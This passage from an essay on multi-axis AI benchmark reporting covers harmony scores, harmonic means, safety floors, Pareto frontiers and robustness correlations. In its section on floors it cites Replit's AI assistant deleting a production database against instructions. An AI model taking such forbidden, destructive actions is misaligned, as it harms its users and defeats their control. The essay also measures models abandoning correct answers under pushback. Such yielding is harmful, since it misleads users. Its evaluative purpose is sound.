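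Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest reporting a second number, which they call harmony, alongside the average. They split a benchmark into groups of similar questions and give each group a weight proportional to its size times e^(−((a − m)/b)²), where a is the model's accuracy on the group, m is its overall accuracy and b is set by the typical spread. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are distributed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When they removed overly similar questions, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low harmony but stayed stable on those with high harmony.

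That makes harmony useful for finding lopsided benchmarks, but it can miss lopsided models. If microbiology and plant biology are the only two groups and are equally large, accuracies of 90% and 50% are equally far from the mean of 70%. The two weights are then equal and harmony is 1, the highest possible value. Reporting the two accuracies would be simpler and would show the gap between them.

### The harmonic mean in PRISM-VLM

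Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, built a benchmark around the harmonic mean and then argued that readers should look at the profile first. They tested 42 small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 6,238 items from 15 public benchmarks. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on seven axes:

- accuracy on the original question
- obeying instructions about format
- resisting trap questions, such as one about an object that isn't in the picture
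- answering several questions at once
- sticking to a correct answer under pressure
- counting
- telling a true caption from a false one

Park and Kim use the harmonic mean partly because it prevents a high score on one axis from hiding a low score on another. They also argue that it gives the total that is hardest to predict from accuracy alone, since its correlation with accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the geometric mean and 0.87 for the arithmetic mean. A total should add something to accuracy, but a low correlation doesn't show that what it adds is useful, since random numbers would have an even lower one.

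Switching between the arithmetic and harmonic means moved some models by up to 10 places, although the rankings as a whole stayed similar. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's seven scores have an arithmetic mean of 0.55, ahead of the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B at 0.51. Its harmonic mean is only 0.31, far behind Qwen's 0.45, because it scored just 0.078 for sticking to correct answers.

The 0.078 comes from a test with up to three follow-up turns. After a correct answer, the tester asks the model to reconsider, then expresses doubt, and finally suggests a specific wrong answer. The conversation ends as soon as the model changes its answer, and the model scores 1 only if it keeps its answer through all three turns. A model that changes its answer when first asked to reconsider therefore gets the same zero as one that adopts the suggested wrong answer. When Park and Kim counted only the second as a failure,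 Haiku's score rose from 0.08 to 0.78.

That one change would double Haiku's harmonic mean to about 0.61 but raise its arithmetic mean by only 0.10. Park and Kim treat the corrected score as an upper bound, since models that gave way early never saw the wrong answer. Even so, the harmonic mean depends most on the weakest axis, so it also magnifies the effect of any doubts about how that axis was defined and measured.

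The harmonic mean doesn't stop models from tying either. These three have totals that Park and Kim could not distinguish statistically:

| Axis | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.611 | 0.686 | 0.697 |
| Resisting trap questions | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.517 |
| Sticking to correct answers | 0.890 | 0.314 | 0.357 |
| Telling true captions from false | 0.811 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
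| Harmonic mean of all seven axes | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.576 |

A developer whose users often push back on answers would want to know that Qwen3-VL-2B keeps its answer in 89% of cases, while the other two models do so in about a third. The total does not show this difference, which is why Park and Kim treat the profile as the "primary reporting unit" and the total as a summary. They have not yet shown that either predicts how well a model does in actual use.

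### Floors and rare, severe failures

Some failures are so serious that no amount of capability should make up for them. Rabanser and colleagues, who study the reliability of AI agents, mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They compute a safety score but leave it out of their overall reliability average, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

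Averaging safety with other dimensions can hide rare but severe violations. Their formula for the safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent whose only violations are of the highest severity, in 1% of tasks, therefore scores 0.99. If it also scores 0.80 on each of three other dimensions, its average across all four is 0.8475. An otherwise identical agent that never breaks a rule averages 0.85, so the two averages are the same when rounded to two decimals.

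A stricter mean doesn't help here, because it penalizes low scores and 0.99 isn't low. Both agents have a harmonic mean of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.80. The safety score itself also trades severity against frequency, so an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as the one that causes a catastrophe in 1%. Readers can see the rate of severe failures only if it is reported separately.

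Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, or floor, which is a minimum that a model must reach on one axis before its results on the other axes count. They borrow the idea from older engineering fields such as aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, whatever an aircraft's other merits. Checking a floor for rare events takes many test runs, though. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate of severe failures is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without one, and for a rate below 1 in 10,000, about 30,000.

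Floors can apply to ordinary axes too. Suppose a buyer sets a robustness floor of 60. This rules out model A, which scores 50, and leaves models B (70) and C (65). The buyer still has to choose between model B's extra 10 points of capability and model C's extra 15 points of usability. A second floor of 65 for capability would leave only model B. Floors can therefore narrow a choice without anyone setting weights, but they don't always reduce it to one model.

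Where a floor is set matters a great deal. Raising the robustness floor from 60 to 66 would exclude model C by a single point, which may well be smaller than the error in the score. Even a floor of 60 would exclude a model that scored 59 in robustness and 100 on everything else. An average at least changes only slightly when one score changes slightly.

Robustness in this example is a ratio, which can mislead buyers. Model A keeps only half of a high score, but its perturbed score of 45 still beats model C's 39. If the buyer cares how often the model handles badly worded requests, a floor of 40 on the perturbed score makes more sense, since it keeps models A and B and excludes model C. Buyers should set the floor on the result they need, which may not be one of the published axes.

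### Projects that refuse a composite

Several projects publish no overall score. CodeSOTA's *LLM evaluation*, a page of benchmark results reviewed in October 2026, has no composite leaderboard because percentages on knowledge tests, coding pass rates, agent success rates and Elo ratings "describe different measurements". Artificial Analysis rescales Elo ratings so that they can be averaged with other results, but the average then depends on the choice of scale.

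*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes CALAMITA, a benchmark with more than 80 contributors. Its 22 challenges include translation, fairness and code generation. The organizers encouraged contributors to design a metric suited to each task so that others could study performance in detail. They deliberately name no winner among the four models compared, which was probably easier with so few.

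The *ADELE technical blog* objects to the statistical case for reporting one number. It notes that the analysis behind Epoch AI's "Claudiness" used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. It also calls it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. The blog favors defining a moderate number of ability scales in advance and scoring models on each.

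The complaint about the choice of benchmarks is fair. The charge of inconsistency is less convincing, because the performance of a model with a single underlying ability would still look uneven to people if different tasks were hard for it than for them.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, go furthest by building a separate profile for each application. They work at the software company EPAM Systems and argue that an engineer needs to know how good a model is for one task, in one system, at one cost. They built three small but complete applications: one moves databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, one answers questions about documentation, and one automates office support. Each has its own data, scoring method and axes. The documentation chatbot adds axes for retrieval and citation, and the support agent adds axes for the changes it makes to other systems.

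Every measurement in these profiles is recorded with its context, including the data version and the configuration, and the software blocks comparisons between values from different contexts. This matters because the same change can have different effects in different deployments. In one result, a single configuration change improved the classification of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another and made no difference in a third. The average of the three is a gain of 0.4 points, which does not match the result in any of them.

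The profiles also revealed gaps between reported and real success. When Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of migrated database code against a real Oracle database, they could confirm only 108 as correct. In the support application, agents actually completed between 0.5 and 1.8 changes per run depending on the model, but only between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on the agent framework. Some of these comparisons rest on small samples or single runs, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

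Because the profile is so precise, it doesn't transfer to other systems. A hospital can't use EPAM's results for its own records system and would have to build another test. Grynets and colleagues accept this, and they assume that a team has already used public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist. On that view, a team would use single scores to cut 50 models to five, and a profile to choose one of the five.

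### Cherry-picking, cost and the missing last axis

People who prefer a single score worry, with some reason, that a table lets every developer advertise the column it wins. In Park and Kim's results, Gemini 3 Flash led overall, but other models scored higher on four of the seven axes, so other developers could truthfully claim first place on at least one axis. Some wins may also be due to chance. If two equally good models were compared on seven independent axes, each with a 5% risk of a false difference, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be about 30%.

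A developer can mislead readers by quoting only the axis on which its model scores best, but this works only if they don't see the rest of the table. When an outside evaluator fixes the axes in advance and tests every model on all of them, as HELM did, readers can easily find the columns a developer left out. A single score offers the same protection, but averaging isn't necessary to get it. A developer can still quote one column in a press release, and many readers won't look up the others.

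Cost is a stronger objection. Testing robustness means rerunning many items in altered form, and *AgentPerturb* does this twelve times per item. Judging the answers can cost more than producing them. Grynets and colleagues found that 1,802 calls to judge models cost over twice as much as converting the files being judged. HELM Lite cut costs partly by running each test with one random choice of examples instead of three, and it dropped the robustness axis.

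Adaptive testing, which uses the latent-trait models of the previous section to pick the most informative questions for each model, can recover some of this cost. In a trial that Stanford CRFM published in June 2025, it estimated a model's ability more accurately than the same number of randomly chosen questions. However, it needs difficulty ratings based on earlier models' answers, so it helps least with newly written perturbations, where a robustness axis adds the most cost.

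The list of axes also has no natural end. Liang and colleagues conceded that nobody can measure every quality that matters, and they listed what HELM left out. Park and Kim say that their seven axes omit calibration, tool use, long conversations and performance in other languages. They meant to keep an axis only if it helped to distinguish models beyond what the other six did, but they kept the one for answering several questions at once, which has a 0.95 correlation with accuracy. The results also become hard to read. HELM's 98 pairs for 30 models come to almost 3,000 numbers, ignoring gaps.

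A composite has the same problem less visibly, because any quality it leaves out has a weight of zero. Readers of a profile can at least see which axes were chosen. But they cannot tell which missing axis would have changed their decision, and a long table can look more complete than it is.

People who argue for separate axes tend to average them anyway. HELM reported a mean win rate, and Park and Kim use a harmonic mean. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate but average consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights, while advising users to look at the individual metrics. This mostly reflects a real need, though it looks inconsistent. Readers want to know roughly which models are ahead, and if the researchers don't supply a total, someone else will.

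How the scores are averaged matters less if the separate scores are also published. Readers can then compute an average with whatever weights they like, but they can't recover the separate scores from an average alone. Park and Kim plan to release their item-level results partly so that users can make their own summaries, for example by adding an axis or changing the weights, without running the models again.

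## The case for Pareto charts

A buyer with separate scores can rule out some models without deciding how to weight the scores. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Anyone who wants more of each quality should prefer the dominant model. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. A Pareto chart plots all the models, usually on two axes, and marks the frontier.

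Models A, B and C are all on the frontier, because A leads in capability, B in robustness and C in usability. A model D that scored 65 on all three axes would be the only one off the frontier, because B, which scores 70 on each, would dominate it.

Checking for dominance only requires comparing scores on the same axis, so an evaluator can use an Elo rating for one axis and a percentage for another without converting between them. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, point out that rescaling a score leaves the frontier unchanged. The method also works for ratings that have an order but no fixed unit, such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

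### Dominance and weights

If model X dominates model Y, then X has the higher weighted average under every set of positive weights. The difference between their averages is the sum, over all axes, of the weight times X's lead on that axis. No lead is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. The same holds for the geometric and harmonic means of positive scores, since both rise whenever any one score rises. If the overall score is the minimum across axes, X and Y can tie, but Y can't score higher. A buyer can therefore rule out Y without first choosing weights.

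The converse fails, because a model can be undominated and still win under no weighting. Take three models with scores on two axes: E has (90, 50), F has (50, 90) and G has (65, 65). None dominates another. If w is the weight on the first axis, the weighted averages are

- E: 50 + 40w
- F: 90 − 40w
- G: 65

G beats E only if w is below 0.375 and beats F only if w is above 0.625, so no weight ranks G first. G comes closest at equal weights, where it trails both by 5 points.

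Some buyers would still choose G, because it is the only one of the three that meets a floor of 60 on both axes, and it has the highest minimum. It also ranks first under the harmonic mean, with 65 against 64.3 for each of the others, although it ranks last under the geometric mean. With the chart, buyers can make this choice themselves, whereas a weighted average would have ruled G out without anyone noticing.

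A good objection to this defence of G is that a buyer who sends each task at random to E or F, with equal chances, can expect an average of 70 on both axes, which is better than G. This objection holds only if both scores are averages over tasks and the buyer is willing to run two models. Random assignment doesn't help a buyer who needs each task to go well on both axes at once.

### A frontier for ten models

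Xu and colleagues published clean and perturbed scores for ten models on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table lists the models from highest to lowest clean score. The last two columns give each model's layer, where layer 1 is the frontier.

| Model | Clean score C | Perturbed score P | Ratio P/C | Layer using C and P | Layer using C and P/C |
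|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 0.534 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 0.943 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 0.956 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 0.842 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 0.726 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 0.859 | 4 | 2 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 0.845 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 0.569 | 6 | 4 |
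| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 0.595 | 7 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 0.975 | 6 | 1 |

A model is on a two-axis frontier if its second score is higher than that of every model above it in the list. With the perturbed score as the second axis, the frontier has two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is on it because no model is above it, and GPT-5.6-Sol is on it because its score of 80.6 is higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 47.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro misses the frontier by 0.3 points, and no model further down comes close to 80.6.

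With the ratio as the second axis, the same procedure keeps four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol remain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is added because its ratio is slightly higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's, and Kimi-K3 is added because its ratio is the highest of all. But Kimi-K3's clean score is only 40, and its score on the perturbed tasks is 39.0, about half of GPT-5.6-Sol's 80.6. Using the difference C − P instead of the ratio keeps the same four models.

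Replacing the perturbed score P with the ratio P/C, where C is the clean score, can add models to the frontier but, exact ties aside, can't remove any. P is C times the ratio, so a model that beats another on both C and P/C must also beat it on P. The added models have lower clean scores than the models that had excluded them, but keep a larger share of those scores under perturbation.

The better chart depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher studying why some models degrade less has good reason to look at Kimi-K3. A buyer who needs finished work should use the perturbed score. A buyer who has only the ratio chart can set a floor on the clean score, and any floor above 40 removes Kimi-K3.

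### Layers

A frontier does not rank the models that are not on it. Schuff and colleagues propose ranking them in layers, by removing the frontier, finding the frontier of the models that are left, and repeating until every model has a layer. In the table, removing DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol leaves DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead of every other remaining model on both C and P, so it forms layer 2 by itself. Claude Opus 5 then forms layer 3 in the same way. The ten models form seven layers on the chart of C and P but only four on the chart of C and P/C. Kimi-K3 is in the sixth layer on the first chart and on the frontier of the second.

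Layers are useful when a buyer can't use some of the models. For a company that doesn't buy from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on the frontier, because only GPT-5.6-Sol dominates it. Recomputing the frontier for the available models is even better, and it's easy if the evaluator has published all the scores.

But layers are a poor way to rank models. A model in layer 2 is worse than at least one model in layer 1, but not necessarily all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 4 points on the clean score and leads it by 33.3 on the perturbed score. The layers put Flash first, even though it has the higher weighted average only if the clean score gets more than 89% of the weight.

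Schuff and colleagues tried their method on 15 systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences supporting each answer. Ten came from a public leaderboard, and they constructed the other five from the answer key as extreme cases. Comparing the systems on up to 14 automatic scores gave seven Pareto layers, with the answer key alone in the first. Comparing them on six measures from human participants, such as usability, mental effort and completion time, gave only three layers, with eight of the 15 systems in the first. One of those eight was a constructed system that probably no buyer would want, because it gave random answers next to the correct supporting sentences.

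A developer can also exploit this by optimizing a single score. Schuff and colleagues concede that doing so is enough to put a system on the frontier, since no other system can dominate one that has the best score on an axis to itself. They reply that a truly remarkable system would dominate every system on the existing frontier and form a new frontier alone, which is much harder to fake. They are right, but few buyers can wait for such a system.

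### Small leads and ties

The APEX-Agents scores come from 25 tasks, so the frontier is much less certain than it looks in the table. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. If the mean is 0.88, the standard deviation across tasks is at most √(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.325, which happens when every task scores exactly 0 or 1. The standard error is therefore at most 0.325/√25, or 6.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is on the frontier because its clean score is 2.5 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's. If GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 3 points higher on the clean tasks, it would have dominated all nine other models.

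A frontier is therefore as sensitive to small differences as a floor is. One remedy is to count small differences as ties. If the threshold here is 10 points, GPT-5.6-Sol dominates DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because they tie on the clean score and GPT-5.6-Sol is far ahead on the perturbed one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ties with GPT-5.6-Sol on both scores and replaces DeepSeek-V4-Flash beside it on the frontier.

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) use statistical tests in *PerfArena* to decide what counts as a tie. They asked 13 models to write programs in seven languages and measured the running time, energy use and peak memory of the programs that worked. They kept the three measures separate because users' priorities differ.

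For each problem and language that two models both solved, the model with the better measurement counted as the winner. Rua and colleagues used these wins to estimate a strength for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a language model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. They then resampled the problems at random 10,000 times to test which differences in strength were significant, correcting for the 78 pairs of models tested. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none.

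They ran this on two sets of problems:

| Problem set | Problems | Models on the frontier | Models that GPT-6 Astra dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode puzzles | 99 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 12 |
| Compute-heavy programs | 10 | GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 12 |

The Pareto charts for these three measures are about as clear as they can be, because GPT-6 Astra is on both frontiers and dominates nearly every other model.

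GLM-5.3-Flash's place is much less justified. It solved only 22 of the 70 combinations of problem and language in the compute-heavy set, too few for the tests to distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra, which solved all 70. Correctness wasn't one of the three axes, so its failures didn't count against it. They even helped it, because they left less data to show that its programs were worse. Adding correctness as a fourth axis would almost certainly have removed it.

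Tie rules therefore tend to favour models with little data. An evaluator can limit this by requiring a minimum number of results for each model, or by marking a model as "not yet separated" instead of giving it the same symbol as a proven leader. Rua and colleagues warn that a tied leader on the compute-heavy set is not necessarily as efficient as GPT-6 Astra.

Rua and colleagues write that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting. This is true of exact scores, but when close scores count as ties, a dominated model can still be slightly ahead on some axis. For example, GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Fable 5.1 on the LeetCode problems, but Fable's average chance of winning on memory was 51% against Astra's 50%. That difference is probably noise, but a buyer who cares only about memory has no evidence for preferring Astra.

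In an unlucky case, ties can even leave the frontier empty. Suppose differences under 5 points count as ties, and three models have these scores:

| Model | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| J | 50 | 56 | 54 |
| K | 54 | 50 | 56 |

A rule that counts small score differences as ties can leave no model on the Pareto front. For example, if H beats J by 6 points on axis 1 and ties with it on the other axes, H dominates J. If J dominates K in the same way on axis 2, and K dominates H on axis 3, then every model is dominated by another. This didn't happen in *PerfArena*, but an evaluator who uses a tie rule should check for it.

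### Frontiers from pairwise votes

Some leaderboards are built from votes rather than scores. On the website Arena, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method for finding the Pareto frontier from such votes when each vote belongs to an axis, such as coding or creative writing.

Under a stricter definition of dominance, a model drops off the frontier only if another model is better on every axis. It is used because when two models tie on an axis, someone who cares only about that axis has no grounds to discard either. This definition can enlarge the frontier but never shrink it.

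The method works in rounds:

1. For each undecided model and each axis, collect votes against randomly chosen opponents. The share of wins estimates the model's score on that axis.
2. For each undecided model, compute a margin that measures how clear its status is. For a dominated model, this is the smallest of its rival's leads across the axes, taking the rival for which that smallest lead is largest.
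3. If the largest margin is well above the statistical error, settle that model as on or off the frontier and stop collecting votes on it. Recompute the margins and repeat.
4. When no remaining margin is large enough, collect roughly four times as many votes per model and axis, which halves the error, and start again.

Shan and colleagues proved that, barring exact ties, this method finds the correct frontier with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. It needs fewer votes because it collects them for the doubtful cases. In tests on recorded votes, a version that kept collecting votes on every model needed between 4 and 17 times as many.

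The number of votes is still enormous. Shan and colleagues tested the method by drawing repeatedly from three sets of recorded votes, so that the same vote could come up many times:

| Vote set | Models | Axes | Models on the frontier | Recorded results | Average number of draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 3 | 73,135 | 86.8 million |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4,305 | 124.3 million |
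| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23,458 | 8.8 million |

The number of votes needed grows with the square of 1/margin, so halving a margin quadruples it. In the Arena and SearchArena data, the smallest margin was less than half a percentage point in win rate. The method found the frontier implied by the recorded votes in every trial, which suggests that it is cautious and that fewer votes might often be enough. But SearchArena has only about one recorded vote for every 29,000 draws the method needed, so nobody should be confident that its five frontier models are the true ones.

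The Arena frontier also depends on how tied votes are counted. Shan and colleagues left out votes where the user called the answers equally good or equally bad, which were 27% to 38% of the total. Counting each tie as half a win for both models added MiniMax-M1 to the frontier. Fitting a statistical model of ties instead added MiniMax-M1 and removed ChatGPT-4o. Neither method changed the SearchArena or VisionArena frontiers.

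The choice of axes had an even larger effect. With general questions, coding and mathematics as the three axes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone on the Arena frontier. Replacing general questions with instruction following brought back ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3. (The votes date from July 2025 or earlier, so these frontiers are of historical interest only.)

### More axes, fewer exclusions

Adding an axis can easily put more models on the frontier, and it can't remove any unless models tie on the existing axes. On the LeetCode problems, GPT-6 Astra dominates GPT-5.6 Luna on speed, energy and memory. But Luna's programs take only 1.23 times as long to run, and Luna costs about a twelfth as much per correct program. That is less than any other model in the comparison, so no model could dominate Luna if cost were a fourth axis.

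The frontier's growth rate is easiest to see when the axes are independent, meaning that a model's rank on one axis doesn't help predict its rank on another. Suppose ten models are ranked from best to worst on the first of two axes, as in the APEX-Agents example. The model in place u is on the frontier only if it has the best second score among the top u models, which has a probability of 1/u. The expected size of the frontier is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

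The general formula is in Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*. For n models on k independent axes without ties, the expected number on the frontier is n times the probability that one given model is on it:

expected number = n × Σ (−1)^(u−1) × (n−1 choose u−1) / u^k, summed over u from 1 to n

For ten models this gives:

| Independent axes | Expected number of models on the frontier, out of 10 |
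|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 9.4 |

With two axes, the chart excludes about seven of the ten models, and with four it excludes about three. With HELM's 30 models and seven metrics, about 26 models would be on the frontier if the metrics were independent. Adding models is much less of a problem than adding axes, since even 50 models on two independent axes would leave only about 4.5 on the frontier.

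With enough axes, the chart also stops excluding any models. The chance that one model beats another on all k axes is 1/2^k, and there are n(n − 1) ways to choose a winner and a loser from n models. The expected number of such pairs falls to about 1 when k is roughly twice the base-2 logarithm of n. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for large n, the number of dominated models changes abruptly around this value. The number grows without limit when k is well below the threshold and is almost certainly zero when k is well above it. The formula gives about 7 axes for 10 models and 13 for 100. At the threshold, one dominated model is left on average, and each further axis halves that number.

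Real axes are rarely independent. If good models tend to be good at everything, the frontier stays small however many axes there are. With 35 models and five independent axes, about 21 or 22 models would be on the frontier, but the Arena data had only three. VisionArena also had three, compared with the between 11 and 12 expected if its axes were independent. In *PerfArena*, running time and energy use gave almost identical rankings, so the number of independent axes was closer to two than three.

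The size of the frontier is therefore informative in itself. A small frontier on many axes means the axes mostly agree, so a single score would have lost little. If the frontier includes nearly every model, either the axes disagree or there are too many of them for the number of models, and the chart is little more than a profile without the numbers. A Pareto chart is most useful between these extremes, with two or three axes that measure different things and at least ten or so models.

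### Drawing the chart

The temptation with three axes is to draw three charts of two axes each. This can exclude models that belong on the frontier. Models A, B and C are all undominated on three axes, but each of them drops out of at least one of the two-axis charts:

| Chart | Dominated model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and robustness | C | B is ahead on both |
| Capability and usability | B | A is ahead on capability and equal on usability |
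| Robustness and usability | A | C is ahead on both |

A model can be off the frontier in all three two-axis charts and still have the best average. Suppose one model scores 60 on every axis and three rivals score (70, 70, 10), (70, 10, 70) and (10, 70, 70). In each two-axis chart, one rival beats it with 70 on both axes. But no rival dominates it on all three axes, and its average is 60 while each of theirs is 50. The evaluator should therefore compute the frontier on all the axes together and mark its members the same way in every two-axis chart.

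A stepped line, which runs level from each frontier model and then drops to the next, marks exactly the region that the existing models dominate. A straight line or smooth curve would suggest that a buyer could have any combination of scores along it, which is roughly true only for someone who can split tasks between two models. The dominated models should stay on the chart in a paler colour, with error bars on every point, so that readers can see which models narrowly miss the frontier. In the APEX-Agents chart, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would appear at almost the same point as GPT-5.6-Sol, which is more informative than its absence from a list of frontier models.

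For four or more axes, many publications use a radar chart. Each axis is a spoke, and a line joins a model's scores into a polygon. Readers tend to judge the polygons by their area, which is misleading. The polygon consists of triangles between neighbouring spokes, and its total area is

area = ½ × sin(360°/k) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r_k r₁)

where k is the number of axes and r₁ to r_k are the scores in the order of the spokes. Only neighbouring scores are multiplied together. With three axes every spoke is next to every other, so the order makes no difference. With four or more, the area depends on the order, which the designer is free to choose.

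A model that scores 90 on two axes and 30 on the other two has an area of 7,200 on a radar chart if the high scores are next to each other, but 5,400, a quarter less, if high and low scores alternate. A model that scores 60 on all four axes has an area of 7,200 in any order. The designer can therefore make the two models look equal, or make the even one look clearly better, by reordering the axes.

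The area of a radar chart also exaggerates differences, because doubling every score quadruples the area, however many axes the chart has. The area is in effect an aggregate score, and most readers don't know they are using its formula.

A radar chart does show dominance correctly. If one model dominates another, its polygon covers the other's completely, whatever the order of the spokes. This is easy to see with two or three models, but with ten the polygons overlap too much to read. A table of scores for the models on the Pareto frontier is then clearer.

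## Does a capability score already tell how robust a model is?

If capability scores already predict robustness, testing robustness separately costs money and gives buyers no new information. HELM's developers dropped their robustness tests partly for this reason. Supporters of reporting the two separately reply that models with the same capability score can lose very different shares of their performance when conditions change.

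Both sides can be partly right, because capability and robustness can be positively correlated without making a separate robustness score redundant. If the correlation is 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of the variation in robustness (0.8²) and leaves 36% unexplained. Someone could then rely on the capability score to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but could easily pick the more fragile of two strong models.

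### Ten models on altered agent tasks

The most direct test on current agents is *AgentPerturb*, which is also the source of the ten-model frontier above. Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative loss on the altered tasks with its capability, measured by the highest published score in the model's family on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Model | Capability index | Relative loss on APEX-Agents | Relative loss on Toolathlon |
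|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% | 22.1% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. The Toolathlon figure understates the typical loss, because models with higher initial scores tended to lose a smaller share of their points. The mean of the ten relative losses on Toolathlon is 29.9%.

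The most capable models lost less. The three with the highest index scores lost an average of 8.0% on APEX-Agents and 17.4% on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost 27.4% and 35.2%.

Individual models often don't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is one point higher on the capability index, lost less than 5% of its score. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied on the clean tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as large a share of its score, despite being 16 points higher on the index.

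Xu and colleagues measured the overall relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They found a weak positive association that was not statistically significant on either benchmark. The table gives the correlations calculated from their published scores. It also shows how well each model's clean score on a benchmark predicts the same results.

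| Result to predict | Correlation with the capability index | Correlation with the clean score on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score kept, APEX-Agents | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| Share of the score kept, Toolathlon | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Perturbed score, APEX-Agents | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Perturbed score, Toolathlon | 0.53 | 0.98 |

Ten models are far too few to estimate these numbers precisely. A rank correlation across ten models must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Capability could therefore predict the share kept very well, or it could be slightly misleading. An evaluator would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

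Showing that capability doesn't guarantee robustness is much easier, because one clear exception is enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell by 41 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 25 tasks. Ten models are therefore enough to show that a capability score sometimes misleads, but too few to show how often.

The correlations are higher for the perturbed score than for the share kept, at least partly because a model that can't do a task usually can't do an altered version of it either. A buyer who wants finished work can learn a good deal about how candidates will rank on altered tasks by testing them on similar clean ones, and less from a general capability index.

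Some features of the experiment probably weaken the measured link with capability. Each model attempted each clean task once, so the relative losses are very noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. The index scores are for the best configuration in each family, which may not be the one Xu and colleagues ran. All ten models worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, which may suit some of them badly. Kimi-K3 has the third-highest index score but the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents, so its small loss there may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a harness that suits it.

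### Which alterations hurt

A capability score would have to predict several kinds of robustness, because the changes that hurt performance most differ between benchmarks. For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, changes to the written procedures hurt performance most on APEX-Agents, where irrelevant additions did more damage than missing or wrong information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any of the other eleven kinds of alteration.

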